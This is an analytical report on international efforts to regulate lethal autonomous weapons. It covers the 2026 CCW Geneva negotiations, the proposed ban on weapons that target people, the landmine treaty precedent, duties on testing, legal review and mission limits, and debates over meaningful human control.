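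Human emotion also restrains people. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recalls a sniper team in Afghanistan that noticed a girl of about five or six circling its position with goats and reporting on it by radio to Taliban fighters. The law of war sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities, so she may have been a lawful target, but it did not occur to any of the soldiers to shoot her. Scharre thought a robot programmed only to obey the law would have killed her. Engineers could add a rule about children, but somebody would have to foresee that case and many others like it.

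The My Lai massacre of 1968 supports both sides of the debate over a ban. American soldiers murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers, which a properly programmed machine would not have done. But Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors and got them out. A machine would have done this only if someone had programmed it to oppose its own side.

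### Existing law, bases and borders

Le Poidevin reports that Russia and the United States argue existing law is enough. Civilians, prisoners and the wounded already have full legal protection, so a new ban would add nothing for them if armies obeyed the rules. It would mainly protect able-bodied enemy soldiers, whom an army may lawfully attack even while they sleep. Opponents of a ban can fairly ask why the law should protect a soldier from a munition that selects him but not from a shell.

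States have protected soldiers from particular weapons before. An 1868 declaration outlawed small exploding bullets, and the CCW protocol on blinding lasers protects the eyes of soldiers who may still lawfully be shot. Supporters of a ban also doubt that the existing protections would work if nobody were present to apply them. Telling engineers not to build weapons that look for people is a clearer instruction than telling them to build ones that respect surrender.

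Opponents of a ban have a better point about substitution. If a ban stops an army from using a precise munition against soldiers in a village, the army may shell the village instead, and more civilians could die. This is most likely where jamming prevents the use of piloted drones. Nobody knows how often commanders would face this choice, and that would depend on how well each army's remote links worked.

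The two usual reasons for autonomy, speed and jamming, are weak when an automatic weapon defends a base or a border against people. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 300 metres in one second, but a person running with a rifle needs more than a minute, long enough for a guard to look at a screen. Jamming matters little because a cable can connect a fixed gun to its operator.

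The remaining reason to use automatic guns is a shortage of people to stand guard. Guards fall asleep, attackers may come from several sides, and Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. A fence and warning signs would keep most civilians away from an automatic gun, but refugees and smugglers cross borders where they find no guards.

American policy is already stricter about weapons that target people in this setting. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles can skip review by senior officials only if they target materiel. Türkiye's delegate was more permissive in September 2026. She said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised, "including for self-protection". She did not say whether a machine could protect itself by shooting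 someone who approached it.

### What the landmine treaty achieved

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the nearest precedent, since it outlaws a weapon because a person sets it off. It covers mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to kill or injure. The CCW's 1996 protocol had applied only to mines "primarily designed" to explode this way, and the treaty's drafters dropped "primarily" so that governments could not exempt a mine by claiming it had another purpose.

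The treaty still allows soldiers to use directional mines such as the American Claymore if a person watches the area and fires the mine by hand, but not if a tripwire sets it off. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would draw almost the same line, allowing a gun that an operator fires at an attacker but forbidding one that selects its own human targets.

More than 160 states had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines by 2025, and its parties have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Open trade in these mines has almost disappeared, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from more than fifty to about a dozen. The United States never joined, but it has hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2024 *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded recent use by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, Iran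 and North Korea, none of which had joined.

The treaty probably prevented many casualties, but the number cannot be determined from the survey's figures. The survey counted about 25 people killed or injured each day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. By 2024 the total had risen to 6,279, or 17 a day, and roughly nine in ten of the victims whose status was known were civilians. These totals include casualties from unexploded shells and homemade mines. Clearance work and the end of several wars contributed to the earlier fall, and fighting in Ukraine, Syria and Myanmar contributed to the later rise.

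In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Le Poidevin attributes the departures to Russian threats. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers had recommended withdrawal in March 2025 because the danger to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and they wanted their forces to be free to choose their weapons. Russia, which is outside the treaty, was laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although several other parties objected that it does not allow suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

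The withdrawals show that a ban on a whole class of weapons is least likely to last where governments expect an invasion by a state that has not accepted the ban. In Geneva too, Poland and the three Baltic states back the American-led draft articles, which do not ban targeting people. Finland, however, supports the two-tier approach.

Most of the public anger about mines in the 1990s was over those that stayed in the ground and maimed farmers and children years after the fighting ended. A loitering munition that destroys itself after forty minutes does not cause that harm. The mine treaty is therefore good evidence that states can ban a weapon based on how it is triggered, but weaker evidence that they will have the same reason to do so again.

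### Weapons aimed at vehicles with people inside

A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and a munition that destroys it will probably kill them. The ICRC's proposed ban would not cover that munition, because its target profile represents a tank. Other cases are less clear. The answers in the table follow from a plain reading of the ban's wording, and lawyers would dispute some of them.

| What the munition looks for | Banned? | Reason |
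|---|---|---|
| The heat outline of a person | Yes | The profile represents a person |
| A rifle at chest height | Almost certainly | Somebody must be holding it |
| The signal of a particular phone | Probably | The phone stands in for its owner |
| A motorcycle with a rider | Probably | The rider's body is part of the pattern |
| A pickup truck | Probably not | The profile represents a vehicle, though someone is usually driving |
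| A tank | No | The profile represents a military vehicle |

Critics can call the line arbitrary, since attacks on tanks also kill people and the munition would not detect a white cloth that a surrendering crew put on the turret. The legal argument still gives a reason to treat tanks differently. Civilians seldom drive them, so a tank's legal status is much more stable than a person's. The crew can also stop matching the target profile by leaving the tank, while a soldier on foot who drops his rifle would still match a profile based on human shape.

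Those replies do not help someone whose main concern is dignity, because nobody considered the tank crew as individuals either. To be consistent, a supporter of the dignity argument would have to extend the ban to every crewed vehicle, including warships with hundreds of sailors aboard, or claim that it matters morally whether the software classified the crew or their vehicle. The ICRC's position paper avoids this problem by leaving ethics outside its scope and basing its case for the ban on the law.

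The biggest gap in the ban is that it would still allow weapons that target pickup trucks. Many armed groups fight from pickups, so an army could hunt people with a munition that recognises only vehicles. The ICRC would close this gap with a separate rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Without that rule, armies could easily get around the ban on targeting people.

A sensor that recognises people can also save lives. Engineers might program an anti-tank munition to break off its attack if it detects civilians beside the tank. The proposed wording would allow this, because detecting people would prevent the strike instead of triggering it. But the same software could be used to find and attack people, and an inspector might see no difference until someone changed the settings. Many anti-vehicle mines are easier to inspect. They need a load of about 150 kilograms or more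 to explode, so a person stepping on one will not normally set it off, and inspectors can test this with a press.

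## What must the users of permitted autonomous weapons do?

An army could accept every ban in the first tier and still own thousands of autonomous munitions. The second tier covers how engineers build those weapons, how lawyers and testers check them, what a commander decides before launch and what a government does when a strike goes wrong. Careful armies already take many of these steps, but the Geneva text mostly recommends them instead of requiring them, and several of the more specific ones were dropped from it in 2026.

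### Which duties are a "must"

In the Geneva drafts, "must" generally marks what the law already requires, while "should" marks a recommendation. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS used "should" for limits on a weapon's use, deactivation, legal review, testing, training and measures against bias. It used "must" mainly for accountability, requiring states to hold individuals accountable, prevent and suppress violations, and have a way to investigate incidents.

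The draft introduced its list of reviews, tests and safeguards with the words "in addition to their legal obligations", implying that none of them were already obligations. This was especially misleading for legal review, because Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to review new weapons. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the phrase so that the measures could become requirements.

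The wording on legal review then became stronger. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the 2026 elements, Türkiye's delegate included legal review in her list of paragraphs that use "must", according to the United Nations transcript. Her list also included two paragraphs that seem to concern accountability. It did not include the measures for human control and against bias, but she said it was incomplete.

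| Duty | December 2025 draft | 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of strikes | Should | Apparently kept as "should" |
| Restrict use to "military objects" | Should | Dropped |
| Prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Should | Dropped |
| Make deactivation or self-destruction possible | Should | Apparently kept as "should" |
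| Test, including in realistic simulations | Should | Apparently kept in a looser form |
| Train commanders and operators | Should | Apparently kept as "should" |
| Reduce bias | Should, "as much as possible" | Apparently kept as "should" |
| Review new weapons | Should | "Must", according to each state's own obligations |
| Review modified weapons | Should | Dropped |
| Keep a responsible chain of command | Should, with a related "must" on accountability | Kept, without the reference to ethics |
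| Investigate incidents | Must | Softened to allow for different national obligations |

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report also omits the December draft's references to design and development. The draft had said that states must take the prohibitions and measures into account from the design stage on. The omission weakens several of the other duties, because a commander cannot limit a munition to two strikes if its makers never included that setting.

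### Limits on time, area and strikes

The limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks have changed least. On 3 September the chair said the revised wording was essentially that of the group's 2023 report, with additions to make it usable, according to the UN transcript. The ICRC would also limit the situations in which armies use these weapons, which could keep them out of towns.

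The munition that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks shows what each limit can do. Suppose it now carries several small missiles, so it can strike more than once, and assesses each vehicle once. Thirty civilian vehicles and no tanks enter its search area each hour.

| Time limit | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrong identifications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 180 | 1.8 | 84% |
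| Half an hour | 15 | 0.15 | 14% |

Cutting the time to a twelfth cuts the expected mistakes to a twelfth, but the munition won't attack tanks that arrive in the second hour. The commander can send another munition then, but will have to look at the road again first, which is much of the reason for having a time limit.

A cap on strikes instead limits the worst case. On a six-hour flight, there is a 27% chance of three or more wrong identifications, but a munition capped at two strikes can never hit more than two civilian vehicles. The cap only lowers the expected number of wrong strikes from 1.8 to about 1.4, so it is a poor substitute for a shorter flight.

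A time limit cannot protect a refugee convoy that arrives within the permitted time. If 300 civilian vehicles came down the road in one half-hour, the munition would misidentify three on average, and more if many were the model its software confuses with a tank. The cap would still limit it to two strikes. A commander could get round the cap by launching five munitions at once, which together could hit ten vehicles. The December draft partly dealt with this by referring to the "scale of the operation" as well as to each weapon's attacks.

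The effect of an area limit depends on what lies inside the boundary. Moving the line 500 metres to leave out a road junction could prevent more mistakes than halving the flight time. The munition also has to be able to determine its position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation. Designers can make it end its mission once it can no longer do so reliably. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly requires an autonomous weapon to stop or request further input from an operator if it cannot finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended.

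### Military objectives by nature

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, a bridge on a supply route by location, and a bus carrying soldiers by use. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that qualify by nature, whose legal status is the most stable.

A second reason is that sensors are limited. Suppose five in every hundred lorries on a road carry ammunition. A munition that strikes lorries would be wrong 95 times in 100 even if it recognised lorries perfectly, because it cannot see the load, and a better camera would not change that.

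The restriction in earlier versions of the rolling text referred to military objectives by nature, but the December draft asked states to restrict use to "military objects", which is not the IHL term. A government could take it to mean tanks and warships, or anything that is a lawful target at the time, which would add nothing to the rule of distinction. The July 2026 draft had no restriction of either kind, and in August the ICRC proposed a new one: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) did not include it among the measures listed on 1 September, and nothing suggests that states accepted it in the last three days.

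Bridges are a weak argument against the rule because a person can choose a fixed target and send an ordinary guided missile. Small drones are a much stronger argument. Soldiers at the front face shop-bought quadcopters that carry grenades, and a quadcopter is a civilian object that has become a target through its use. Read strictly, the ICRC's wording would stop an automatic gun from shooting one down, although doing so seldom endangers civilians as much as an attack on a road does. Negotiators could make an exception for objects that are attacking.

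The rule would also forbid autonomous attacks on the pickups that many armed groups fight from. An army fighting such a group would see that as a serious loss, but for the ICRC, preventing such attacks is close to the purpose of the rule.

### Stopping a weapon and keeping it to its orders

The December draft asked states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Under the CCW's mines protocol, a self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when a vital part such as a battery runs out. A munition with a flat battery can no longer attack anyone, but it still contains explosive, and a child might find it.

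Because of the "and/or", a timer alone is enough. The radar-seeking munition without a live link would comply if it self-destructed at the end of its time window, even though nobody could recall it before then. A link can protect civilians much better, provided someone learns of a reason to use it. If a scout reports one hour into the six-hour flight that no tanks are coming, recalling the munition then cuts the expected wrong identifications from 1.8 to 0.3.

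The draft did not specify how reliable the mechanism must be, whereas the mines protocol gives percentages, so designers would have to choose a figure themselves. The M85 bomblet shows that trial results can differ greatly from performance in war. It would also be wise to keep the timer separate from the recognition software, so that one fault cannot disable both.

States dropped a related measure at the end. The December draft said that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would have covered a munition that extends its own search when it finds nothing. If the search grew from half an hour to six hours, the expected number of mistakes would rise from 0.15 to 1.8 without anyone having decided to accept the increase.

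The measure was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye's delegate said for the record that a weapon could still navigate or protect itself within limits that a human had authorised. The following week France's delegate listed the measure among the missing elements, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye's reading seems compatible with the measure, because steering around a hill does not change a munition's mission, whereas widening its search area does.

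Losing the explicit rule may matter less in practice than it seems. A state that lets a munition extend its own flight has not really limited the duration of its attack, so the remaining limits on use should already forbid this. But engineers now have to infer the rule, and a government that wants more freedom can point out that states considered writing it down and did not.

### Testing in realistic conditions

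A test has to resemble the intended use. Suppose the munition's error rate is 0.5% in daylight and 5% at dusk, but averages 1% because only one in nine test vehicles drove past at dusk. Even if the engineers report that average honestly, a commander who relies on it when launching the munition for half an hour at dusk will expect 0.15 wrong identifications when the correct figure is 0.75.

The December draft called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. By 2 September the working text no longer included the word "realistic", and Australia and Mexico wanted it restored, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine's delegate also stressed realistic simulations but supported the wording as it stood. Mexico's delegate argued that tests have to reflect how unpredictable combat is. Britain's delegate asked whether simulations were always needed if a state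 could establish a weapon's performance by other means.

Britain had a reasonable point, because simulations have their own weakness. Engineers can test a virtual munition against ten thousand virtual lorries in an afternoon, but they also wrote the code for how a lorry looks in the rain. If they left out mud on the windscreen, more runs won't reveal the problem. The usual remedy is to stage some of the same scenes on a real range and check that the results agree.

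The group did not settle what a good test consists of. France's delegate named the technical characteristics of testing among the missing elements, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Australia, France and Singapore had earlier suggested softening those standards with a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The softened standards would also have been vague, but testers would have known what to look for. Under the adopted text, people should instead be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, and an army could claim to meet that standard after limited testing.

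### Training and bias

Commanders and operators need to know how test results apply to the place where they are about to launch, because the share of strikes that go wrong depends on the traffic there as well as on the 1% error rate. The December draft called for states to provide training, written guidance and understandable interfaces. An interface that showed the expected number of wrong matches for the chosen area and time would be more useful than one that showed a confidence score.

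Poor training has already contributed to deaths. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen, after the system classified the jet as a missile. The crew had about a minute to question the classification. A British board of inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

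The Tornado case also involved automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports. The December draft treated it separately from bias in a weapon's data and called for states to reduce both "as much as possible". With the loitering munition, automation bias can do harm only before launch, for instance if a commander accepts a computer's estimate of the traffic without asking how old it is. With a supervised weapon, it can keep a person from pressing the stop button.

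Bias in data affects weapons that target vehicles as well as those that target people. If engineers trained the munition mostly on European cars and lorries, it may perform worse on the converted minibuses and overloaded farm trucks of another country. The people who depend on those vehicles would face most of the risk, even if the average error rate stayed at 1%. Engineers can detect this by reporting results separately for each type of vehicle.

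Ukraine's delegate regarded reducing bias as one of the precautions that IHL already requires, and so wanted "must" instead of "should" for these measures. This argument is persuasive when an army knows about a fault, but less so when nobody has discovered it. For example, an officer who knows that the software confuses farm trucks with tanks and launches the weapon at harvest time has hardly taken feasible precautions. Peru's suggestion of "to the extent feasible" would have brought the text closer to the legal standard.

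### How legal review works

A weapon review usually starts with the reviewer, normally a military lawyer, reading what the armed forces asked for, the maker's specifications, the trial results and a description of how troops will use the weapon. The reviewer then checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon breaks the general rules against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons, and whether it is lawful only under certain conditions. The US military departments have their own lawyers for this, and British lawyers examine a weapon at several stages of procurement. Sweden uses a panel that includes medical and technical experts.

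For the munition, a reviewer might approve flights of up to half an hour over roads with no more than thirty civilian vehicles an hour, and forbid its use at dusk until engineers have tested it further. These conditions protect people only if they reach the operator, through the manual or, better, through launch software that blocks longer flights. If they are recorded only in a ministry's files, a battalion could still set the timer to six hours.

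For most weapons, one legal review remains valid for decades. In 1997 the US Army lawyer W. Hays Parks published his review of a new combat shotgun in *The Army Lawyer*. He examined Germany's 1918 protest against American shotguns and the wounds shotguns cause, and found the weapon lawful. A shotgun from that programme works today as it did then, so it doesn't need another review.

Few governments are known to review weapons. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews listed six states that had shared their procedures with it, namely Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and Britain said they carried out reviews but had not shared their instructions. Researchers have since mostly estimated that about twenty or fewer states conduct reviews, although more than 170 are party to Additional Protocol I. The number could be higher because some governments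 may review weapons in secret.

Joining the protocol does not determine whether a state reviews its weapons effectively. Ukraine's delegate pointed out on 2 September that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones. The United States is the obvious example of the latter. A "must" that applies only according to each state's own obligations therefore adds no duty for states outside the protocol and may change little for parties that already neglect theirs. States without reviewers also tend to buy their weapons abroad and may rely on the seller's review, which was based on the seller's own roads, climate and traffic.

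States are also adapting military procurement to adopt AI more quickly, the subject of a report that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented at a March event (UNODA, 2026). Procurement is when armies specify how people will interact with a weapon and when most legal reviews take place, so a rushed purchase leaves less time for both.

### When the software changes

Suppose an update enables the munition to recognise tanks under camouflage nets. It now finds 98% of tanks instead of 95%, but it mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks instead of 1%, because a lorry under a tarpaulin looks similar to a tank under a net. The expected number of mistakes on the half-hour flight doubles from 0.15 to 0.3. A developer who counts only the tanks found would report an improvement, and the reviewer's approval would rest on an outdated figure.

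Checking each update properly takes a lot of work. With about 300 civilian vehicles per test, weekly updates would require about 15,600 a year. Replaying recordings from earlier trials takes much less work, but after the software has been adjusted many times against the same recordings, it may pass because it fits them and still fail on a new road.

Under the December draft, states were to review changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal reviews, and on 3 September the chair adopted that word throughout the text. Under either word, it is unclear whether the camouflage update counts. Changing only the confidence threshold at which the munition strikes could alter its behaviour more than a month of new code would. Moving a munition from open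 country to a city does not change the munition, but the reviewer's conclusions may no longer hold.

The 2026 elements do not cover the review of modified systems. France listed this among the missing elements, and the US delegate said the group needed more time on when and how states should review modifications. States that agree with the ICRC that a major change makes a weapon new will continue to review updates under Article 36. The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires further testing after changes to a system. The omission matters most for states that neither review updates nor require further testing.

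Lawyers have met a similar problem with cyber weapons, whose developers often rewrite the code for each target. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on that experience to work out when an AI tool that keeps learning should undergo a new review. Medical regulators offer another model. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance under which makers of AI-based medical devices can get planned changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

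A weapons reviewer could do the same. The approval might allow any update that keeps the error rate below 1% on fresh recordings from the region, but require a full review for a new sensor or a new type of target. Engineers could then check each update against the rule without having to argue about whether it is "material".

### Command and investigation

A company's engineers set the munition's confidence threshold, an intelligence officer estimates the traffic, a commander approves the area and time, and an operator launches the munition. If it hits a family car, each could blame another. A responsible chain of command puts the decision on the commander, who must judge whether the threshold and the traffic estimate are good enough for the attack. The operator has a smaller duty, which is to stop and ask for guidance if the road on the screen is much busier than the plan assumed.

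The December draft called for a human assessment of the legal obligations within that chain, and for "due regard" for ethical considerations. The chair gave the chain of command a separate sub-paragraph on 3 September, and the group then cut the reference to ethics, according to Human Rights Watch. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had objected in March to the phrase "chain of human command and control", because such chains must always be human. The word "human" could suggest that another kind of chain is possible.

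States also weakened the duty to investigate. The December version required them to ensure "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations and acting on the findings. The chair said on 3 September that the new version contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Ukraine had argued the day before that the duty is customary law and does not fall exclusively under a state's internal jurisdiction.

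An investigator needs evidence, but the munition destroys its own camera and memory when it strikes. Designers can make it transmit its last picture before the dive, and an army can keep a file with the software version, the search area, the time limit and the name of the officer who approved them. The term "traceability" covered something like this. Britain's delegate explained that it usually refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Now that the term is gone, the duty to investigate no longer comes with any guidance on what armies should record. France listed the practical side of accountability as unfinished work.

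### Fixed numbers or each state's judgement?

Almost every duty in the second tier contains a word such as "adequately", "timely" or "appropriate", and each government applies these terms to its own weapons. Critics can say that this wording lets an army do whatever it was already going to do. Russia wants states to choose the forms of human control, and the Turkish delegate said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

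Defenders of vague wording usually argue that no single number would suit every kind of war, and arithmetic supports this. The table shows how long the munition could search before the expected number of wrong identifications reached 0.15, assuming a 1% error rate everywhere. The traffic figures are invented.

| Place | Civilian traffic | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| City | 2,000 vehicles an hour | 27 seconds |
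| Country road | 30 vehicles an hour | Half an hour |
| Remote stretch of sea | 2 ships a day | Seven and a half days |

A treaty that let every autonomous weapon operate for up to half an hour would be far too loose in cities and far too strict at sea. A single maximum area for all weapons would have the same problem. Aircraft defending themselves against missiles would need different limits again.

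But the table also weakens the defence, because all three time limits come from one number, 0.15 expected mistakes per mission. States could agree on a ceiling for that number and let commanders calculate the time limits. They would probably refuse, because it would look bad in writing that an army flying a thousand such missions would expect to strike 150 civilian vehicles. Each army would also supply its own traffic estimates and error rates, so an optimistic staff could justify almost any flight.

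Vague standards can work when somebody outside the army applies them. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. No treaty set a numerical limit on civilian casualties, so the tribunal judged whether an attack was disportionate by whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. But the judgment came about a decade after the attacks, and no international court is likely to examine most strikes by the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Türkiye, none of which has joined the International Criminal Court.

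Exchanges between governments are the only outside check proposed. India wants states to use the CCW to discuss how they apply the elements at home, and the United States supports voluntary exchanges of practice. Britain valued the legal review clause mainly because it encouraged such exchanges, which the December draft made subject to national security and commercial secrecy. These talks might spread good methods to states that have never reviewed a weapon, but a government with something to hide would not bring it up.

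A requirement to write the limits down would be harder to evade. Before each mission, the commander would record the area, the time window, the cap on strikes, the expected civilian traffic and the error rate, and the army would keep the record. This rule, which was not in the December draft, would work at sea as well as in cities and would not reveal source code. If an officer recorded a six-hour window, thirty vehicles an hour, a 1% error rate and no cap on strikes, the record would show that the officer had accepted an expected 1.8 wrong identifications in advance, and an investigator could ask why.

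## Do the two tiers keep humans in meaningful control?

An officer who records the search area, time limit and error rate before a launch has exercised some control over the attack. Supporters of the two-tier approach want that control to be meaningful, but states chose weaker wording in the 2026 elements. Accidents, experiments and recent wars suggest that a person can approve every strike and still have very little control over the attacks.

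### What makes control meaningful

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The next month, the campaign group Article 36 replied that the government had to explain what kind of control it meant. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and campaigners and diplomats soon adopted the phrase.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. Most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control. But a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without knowing why, has no real control over the attack either. Roff and Moyes thought meaningful control required predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for users, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

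A weapon can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The commander who sent the radar-seeking munition into the valley knew its library of signals and had studied the area, so the information was good. The judgement was fairly timely, since the facts were at most forty minutes old when the munition struck. But nobody could intervene after the launch. A crew with a recall button and no picture of the valley could intervene but would lack good information.

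Some people regard understanding as the core of control. Article 36 complained that the November 2024 rolling text did not clearly require users to understand a system and its potential effects where they use it. Australia's delegate made a more modest request in September 2026 for systems predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript. On this view, the group weakened control when it cut those terms from the final report.

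Accountability supports control, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to check the plan. Conversely, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in a 2015 primer for CNAS that a demanding definition of meaningful human control could rule out ordinary weapons, since soldiers have long fired at targets they could hardly see. They asked that the person using the weapon make an informed, conscious decision and have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly designed and tested and its users properly trained. The radar-seeking munition could meet this standard because they did not require that a person be able to intervene after launch.

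The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a different account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its outcomes must trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

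The munition tracks the commander's reason for attacking radars but not his reason for sparing schoolchildren, because a radar in a school yard sends out the same pulses as a radar on a hill. Engineers could give it a sensor that recognises schools, or the commander could send it only to places without schools, where that reason never arises. Tracing would fail if the engineers understood the software but did not know where the army would use it, while the commander knew the valley but trusted the software without understanding it.

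On this account, a weapon can be under meaningful control when nobody is watching it, and may not be even when a person fires it by hand. This fits the evidence about inattentive operators better than a rule requiring someone to sit at a screen. But governments disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and weapons testers have no obvious way to measure how well a munition tracks them, so the two conditions are more useful to designers than to treaty drafters.

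### Control as a boundary and control as an aim

The two-tier approach can use human control as the test for which weapons to ban or as the goal of regulating the rest. In the first case, a weapon without enough human control falls in the first tier and nobody may use it. In the second, engineers and commanders have duties meant to keep humans in control, and a careless launch is misuse of a permitted weapon.

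Diplomats have wanted human control to help decide which systems are banned and to govern how the rest are used. At the chair's online consultation in January 2026, according to Acheson, one delegation asked for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. The December 2025 draft banned weapons with unforeseeable effects and put "judgement and control" in a separate paragraph on the requirements for lawful use. The ICRC connects the ban to human control. Its delegate said on 1 September 2026 that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. Under the ICRC's approach, states would first ban the systems that make such control hardest, then restrict the rest.

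The choice decides what happens to the munition in the valley, which has no live link.

| Role of control | What counts as control | Result for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | People can supervise the weapon and abort its operation, as in the Latin American-led draft protocol of 2022 | Banned everywhere |
| Boundary | A responsible commander gives the orders, as in the French and German proposals | Permitted |
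| Boundary | People can anticipate and limit the effects of the attack, as in the chair's drafts | Permitted in an empty valley, forbidden where a radar might move beside a school |
| Aim of the duties | Limits, training and a human assessment before launch | Permitted, though the commander may have used it badly |

If engineers added a live link and an abort button, the munition could pass the first test even if its operator saw only the word "radar" and a confidence score. An inspector can check for a button much more easily than for an operator's understanding, so a ban based on that test would be easy to enforce but would miss a weapon whose operator cannot judge the target.

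### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The United States has had its own standard since 2012. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American delegation told the expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level could differ between weapons and between the functions of one weapon. The delegation also distinguished judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. As department policy, it could be rewritten by another secretary.

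According to the United Nations transcript, Sweden's delegate said on 1 September 2026 that many states in Geneva had first supported meaningful human control, and that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was already a compromise. A group of states had noted "growing convergence" around the compromise wording in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

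| Wording | What it asks for | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Enough control over an attack to be more than nominal | None by itself; a treaty could make it binding |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Weapons that let people exercise judgement over force | American policy |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and human control, in amounts that vary with circumstances | Non-binding draft of December 2025 |
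| Control and human judgement | Human judgement, and control that people may exercise indirectly | Non-binding elements of September 2026 |

"Meaningful" set a vague minimum for human control. "Context-appropriate" allowed the required level of control to vary, and brought the Geneva text closer to the American term "appropriate". A state could say that in missile defence, with only seconds to react, the appropriate amount of control after activation was close to none. In September, the Stop Killer Robots delegate objected that the level of control should always be sufficient, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary.

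In the winter of 2025 the chair also moved the phrase from the part of the rolling text on existing IHL to the part on duties specific to these weapons, as he explained to observers in January. Its old position suggested that the law of war already requires human control. The move made it easier to read the phrase as a measure that states were proposing.

On 1 September he suggested reversing the order of the words because several delegations had told him that "human" directly before "control" was unclear. In return, he added a sentence allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they have determined that the attack will comply with IHL. He described the two changes as a package. The same day, UNODA's list of side events included one whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

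Israel's delegate welcomed the new word order because the old phrase was easily read as meaning ongoing human control over a system's operation. Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army uses. The American delegate said that weapons had contained automated control measures for decades, and that these put human judgements into effect. Portugal's delegate objected that the new wording would let an army claim to exercise control with no human in the loop.

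The reversal makes it easier to count a timer or a software boundary as control. But the December draft already listed self-destruct mechanisms among its measures for ensuring human control, so the practical change is smaller than it might seem. The condition about a human determination probably matters more. It would stop a government from calling a weapon controlled just because it had a timer when nobody had assessed the attack. The United States opposed the condition, saying that existing law does not require a specific determination of legality and that making one is not always possible in practice.

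Ireland wanted to go further, because its delegate feared that a single assessment before activation would stand in for human judgement indefinitely and would mean less the longer the weapon operated. He proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". He said this did not mean constant direct control and that armies already met the standard. Singapore's delegate replied that the proposal did seem to demand constant control, which no crew could manage against missiles arriving within seconds.

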